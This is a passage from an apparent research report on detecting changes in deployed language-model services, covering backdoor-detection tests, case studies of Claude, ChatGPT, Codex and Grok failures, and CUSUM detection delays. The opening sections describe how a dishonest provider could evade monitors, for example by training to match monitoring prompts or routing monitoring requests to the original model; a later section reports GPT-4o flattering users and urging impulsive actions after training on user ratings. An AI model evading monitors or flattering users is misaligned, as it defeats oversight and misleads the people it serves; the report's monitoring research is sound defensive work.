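TinyChange contains generic edits, not backdoors, so its results don't directly show whether these tests would detect a backdoor. There is some reason to think they would, because a single step of fine-tuning was often detectable and a working backdoor usually takes much more training than that. Souly and colleagues used 1,000 examples, about twice the longest fine-tuning run in the original TinyChange.

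An attacker might try to evade these tests by using LoRA, or by training the model to keep its old probabilities on the prompts that monitors use. The prompt "x" is public, and Khilar's last attack suggests that adding this constraint to training may not hinder an attacker much. B3IT's prompts are harder to anticipate because they differ between models. A dishonest provider could also recognize monitoring requests and send only those to the original model. Even secret prompts would not expose the undetectable backdoors described by Goldwasser and colleagues.

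An operator would have to distinguish alarms caused by targeted changes from harmless ones. In December 2025, Stability Monitor flagged a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. At another provider, DeepInfra, nearly every fingerprint of one model set off an alarm in November 2025. A more sensitive test detects more of these events. The operator can follow up with a paired benchmark test, but that will miss a targeted change if the benchmark contains no affected questions.

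The timing of a detected change often doesn't help reveal a backdoor either. Poisoned data affects a model during training, so the backdoor arrives with an announced release. The test will detect a change, but the operator expects one and will probably accept the new model and record a baseline that already includes the backdoor.

A monitor can avoid a bad baseline by comparing the service with a trusted copy instead of its own past behavior. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to relays, companies that resell access to other companies' models. The test repeatedly prompts the relay to choose from a short list of options, such as numbers or colors, and compares its choices with those of the official service. This works because models differ in which options they choose most often. With five questions and 250 requests, costing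 at most about five cents, the test detected most substitutions among 16 recent models.

Miao and colleagues found that a different configuration, such as a new system prompt, could also make the test reject a relay that was serving the right model, so a rejection alone does not identify the cause. The test would also miss a backdoor in the official model, because an honest relay would have the same backdoor and the two would match.

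## Quality failures in deployed language models

Outsiders usually learn of a quality failure in a live service only if users complain and the operator later explains what happened. Since 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have published several such explanations, which can serve as rough natural tests of how well monitoring works. In most of these cases, user complaints, not the company's own metrics, prompted the investigation.

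### Claude, August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) describes three bugs in the systems that run its Claude models. The largest began on August 5 and sent about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers meant for an upcoming version that could accept much longer texts. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers increased the misrouted share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Anthropic corrected the routing on September 4.

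This bug affected some customers far more than others. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message to Anthropic's coding tool misrouted. On Amazon's Bedrock platform, the share of Sonnet 4 requests that were misrouted peaked at 0.18%, and on Google's Vertex AI the misrouted share stayed below 0.0004%. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so bad answers were concentrated in particular conversations.

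The other two bugs began in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, or syntax errors into code. The other, in a compiler, sometimes removed the most likely next token from consideration. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* reports that the compiler bug affected the Haiku 3.5 model for almost two weeks. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the bug could appear or disappear when engineers turned on debugging tools.

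Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations did not detect the decline that users reported, partly because, according to McAllister, Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, which made the bugs harder to reproduce. Negative reports rose sharply on August 29, but engineers did not immediately connect the increase with that day's routing change.

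### Would a better chart have found the routing bug?

Anthropic has published the share of requests that the routing bug affected, but not how often those requests got bad answers, so the table applies the CUSUM delay formula with three assumed failure rates. As in the running example, the normal error rate is 10%, the operator grades 1,000 answers a day, and the chart gives one false alarm a year. The last column assumes that the affected share stayed at 16%, although it was that high for only an hour.

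| Assumed error rate on misrouted requests | Delay with 0.8% misrouted | Delay with 16% misrouted |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 155 days | 4 days |
| 50% | 40 days | under half a day |
| 100% | 13 days | about 3 hours |

The bug misrouted about 0.8% of requests for 24 days. The chart would have raised an alarm in that time only if about 70% of the misrouted requests had failed. Grading 100,000 answers a day would cut the detection time from 155 days to 11, but the operator would have to detect a rise of 0.08 percentage points in the failure rate. An ordinary change in what people ask could easily shift the rate by more than that.

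Separate charts for each group of servers would have worked better. Suppose eight of each day's 1,000 graded answers come from misrouted requests, and their error rate is 20%. A chart of those eight alone takes about 11 days to detect the problem. If the operator charts every server group of that size and allows only one false alarm a year in total, detection takes about 24 days.

With 16% of requests misrouted, even the chart of all traffic would have triggered an alarm by about September 2. By then, many users were already complaining and Anthropic was deploying its first fixes.

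These delays apply only if graders mark the affected answers as wrong. If Claude makes a mistake, notices it and still reaches the right answer, the user loses time but the error rate does not change, so a chart of the error rate cannot show the problem. Anthropic's explanation suggests that this happened at least some of the time. The company also said it would start running quality evaluations continuously on its production systems to catch routing errors of this kind, so its earlier tests may mostly have bypassed the faulty route. In the first weeks, the signal in the average was too weak even for an ideal chart to detect, but at the peak the more likely problem was that the evaluations did not measure the failure.

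### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Users of Claude Code complained for about six weeks in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model.

| Change | Dates | Affected use | Result of internal checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, to reduce delays | March 4 to April 7 | Sessions with the default setting | A slight loss of quality, which Anthropic accepted |
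| A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Sessions resumed after an hour's pause | No problem found in code review, automated tests or staff use |
| A prompt that limited the length of replies | April 16 to April 20 | Coding sessions with three models | No loss in several weeks of testing |

The changes overlapped and affected different parts of the traffic, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Neither its evaluations nor its staff's use initially reproduced the problems.

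The second change behaved much like an accidental backdoor. Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. A bug deleted it again on every later turn, so Claude forgot why it had made earlier choices and repeated itself. A benchmark that opens a new session for each question never triggers the bug, because it never includes the hour's pause. An unrelated display change also suppressed the bug in most of the staff's own sessions.

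This bug increased cache misses because each deletion forced the servers to process the conversation again instead of reading it from a cache. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast. Tracking cache misses in resumed sessions might have revealed the bug sooner than any measure of answer quality.

The third change was a prompt instruction to keep final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more. One evaluation in a broader set that Anthropic later ran showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. If this means 3 percentage points, a paired test in which 10% of scores flip needs only about 690 questions to detect it with 80% power. The first evaluations therefore probably missed the drop because they lacked the kind of task it affected, rather than because they had too few questions. Anthropic introduced the prompt on the same day as Opus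 4.7, so there was no earlier data from live use of that model for comparison.

Outside trackers had too little data to help. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes a service that runs 50 coding tasks a day through Claude Code. A change has to reach about 13.8 points to be significant on one day's tasks, 4.8 points on 350 tasks and 2.3 points on 1,400. The length limit lasted four days, or about 200 tasks, so only a drop of at least six or seven points would have been significant.

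An earlier Claude Code bug, in January 2026, lasted only two days. A member of the Claude Code team confirmed it in a Hacker News discussion of a tracker with the same daily sample. In that discussion, one of the creators of SWE-bench, a widely used set of programming tasks, recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day instead, which would be at least 30 times as many runs. Another commenter pointed out the cost.

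### When the metrics improve

OpenAI had plenty of favorable data on its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, but the new version was sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes it as flattering users, validating their doubts, fueling their anger and urging impulsive actions. The rollout finished on April 25, and the company began a full rollback three days later. The change was broad, since it altered the model's default personality in a product that 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

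Before launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations of behavior generally looked good. The company also gave the update to a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers, and how they used the product. Those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and chose to trust the users' response.

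If a thumbs-down counts as an error, a flattering model can lower the recorded error rate, and collecting more ratings only makes the apparent improvement look more certain. Training for the update had also used the same kind of ratings as a new reward signal, so the trial partly measured the behavior that training had rewarded.

OpenAI monitored usage and feedback after the rollout and concluded within about two days that the model was not behaving as intended. It now says it will block a launch on qualitative evidence even when the user trials look good. That rule would have stopped this update, but OpenAI does not report how often expert testers also have doubts about harmless updates.

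Another example took much longer to resolve. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* says that, starting with GPT-5.1, its models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in metaphors. Gizmodo reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched and that OpenAI apparently wasn't very concerned. By March 2026, after further releases, some users were complaining that the word appeared in almost every conversation.

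OpenAI traced ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to rewards it had used to train an optional "Nerdy" personality. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, that personality produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. That is about 78 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT. Accuracy metrics do not detect this kind of change because a goblin in a metaphor does not make an answer wrong. Counting the word for each personality setting would have shown the source immediately, but someone first had to know which word to count.

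### Grok's altered instructions

xAI's chatbot Grok answers people publicly on the social network X. On May 14, 2025, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone changed its system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every request. xAI's statement, which 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reproduces, calls the change unauthorized and says it told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. For a few hours, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's statistics. Wiggers (2025), in *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’*, counted dozens of affected posts. xAI said the person had bypassed its review process for prompt changes. The Decoder (2025) notes that the company had also blamed an unauthorized prompt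 change for an incident that February.

On July 8, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI blamed an update to code that ran before the model received a request; the underlying language model had not changed. KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes the company as saying that the update was active for 16 hours and that outdated code made Grok susceptible to extremist posts by X users.

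A checksum of the model file or an inspection of its weights would therefore have found nothing in July, and would also miss any change made only to a prompt. A checksum of the system prompt could have flagged the May change before it affected any replies, but would have missed the July update unless it also covered the surrounding code. xAI has not published the share of replies affected in any of these incidents, so δ cannot be calculated.

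People noticed Grok's replies quickly because they were public and shocking. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reports that xAI, while removing the July posts, credited "millions of users on X" with helping it identify problems. If the same replies had been scattered across private conversations, each user would have seen only one and might have taken it for a random mistake.

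### User reports as a detector

Users can notice problems that no preselected metric measures, and they see the product exactly as the company delivers it. But a simple count of their complaints dilutes a narrow change as much as any other aggregate does.

Suppose a service answers a million requests a day, gets 10% wrong, and users report one error in 1,000. The company receives about 100 reports a day, with a standard deviation of about 10. If the Claude routing bug affects 0.8% of requests and raises their error rate to 20%, it adds 0.8 reports a day. If it affects 16% of requests, it adds 16. These numbers match those on the chart of 1,000 graded answers, so user reports are no more sensitive than the chart. This low sensitivity may help explain why complaints about Claude became widespread only in late August, more than three weeks after the first bug began.

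The content of user reports can be much more informative than their number. A working model almost never puts Thai characters into an English reply, so a few reports of that symptom are strong evidence of a fault even on a day when the total looks normal. A report also lets engineers read a conversation that privacy rules might otherwise prevent them from seeing. In its 2026 account, Anthropic says that users who submitted feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples ultimately made it possible to find and fix the problems.

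Some users also measure model behavior themselves. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files. The files contained 234,760 tool calls, the steps in which the model reads files, edits them or runs commands. Laurenzo found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. The symptoms fit the three causes Anthropic identified, although the company's account does not confirm every claim in the audit.

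OpenAI tried to make user reports more useful in October 2025, after complaints about its coding tool Codex. Tibo (2025) writes in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that neither the team's own use nor its main product metrics had shown immediate evidence of a problem. The team improved the tool's feedback command so that engineers could trace a report to the hardware that produced the answer, and was soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. It removed some older hardware that performed slightly worse. It also found a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence in less than 0.25% of sessions. Even if all those sessions had counted as failures, a CUSUM chart in the running example would have needed about two months to detect the bug.

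The investigation still missed a separate fault. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by an outside developer, johnzfitch, dates it to a security change in a version of Codex released on October 1, 2025. The developer reported the cause, with benchmarks, 99 days later, on January 8, 2026. Tibo's team had evaluated every version since an earlier one and concluded that performance had not declined, so those evaluations probably did not include the conditions that exposed the fault.

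User reports also produce false alarms, at an unknown rate. The Codex team found no single large fault behind the complaints and attributed some of them to changes in use, such as long conversations that the tool had to summarize repeatedly. The AI Downside's *'Gotten Lazy'* (2026) collected complaints from one week in August 2026 about Perplexity, DeepSeek, Gemini, Codex and Claude. Some concerned prices, usage limits or a retired model rather than worse answers. Investigating every such wave would waste a lot of effort, but dismissing a real one also does harm. Fortune (2026) reports that some Claude Code users canceled their subscriptions and that users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response to their complaints.

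### What the public record leaves out

These cases probably overstate how often users notice a problem before the operator does, because a company has little reason to publish an account of a fault that its monitoring catches within an hour. The cases also leave out changes that neither users nor operators noticed, and the changes suspected in the survey of 189 endpoints remain unconfirmed.

Most of the documented failures were also accidents. The clearest exception is Grok's May prompt change, which someone made deliberately but so crudely that it affected answers to questions about baseball. None of the cases involved a hidden trigger. If the same person had told Grok to slant its answers to only one rare question, the change might not have produced the flood of strange replies that users noticed.

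The companies publish very little of their monitoring data. None of these accounts includes a chart of a quality metric over time, an alarm threshold, a false-alarm rate or the number of answers graded each day. When a company reports that its main metrics showed no problem, outsiders can't tell whether those metrics stayed flat, moved by less than the alarm threshold, or measured something else.

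Developers may disclose even the share of affected requests late or never. On September 9, 2025, Anthropic's status page log, *Model output quality* (2025), said the routing bug affected a "small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. The 16% figure appeared eight days later. In May 2026, OpenAI fixed two faults that could explain about 48 hours of worse results from GPT-5.5 in Codex, but AIScroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* notes that OpenAI published no formal postmortem and did not identify the faults.
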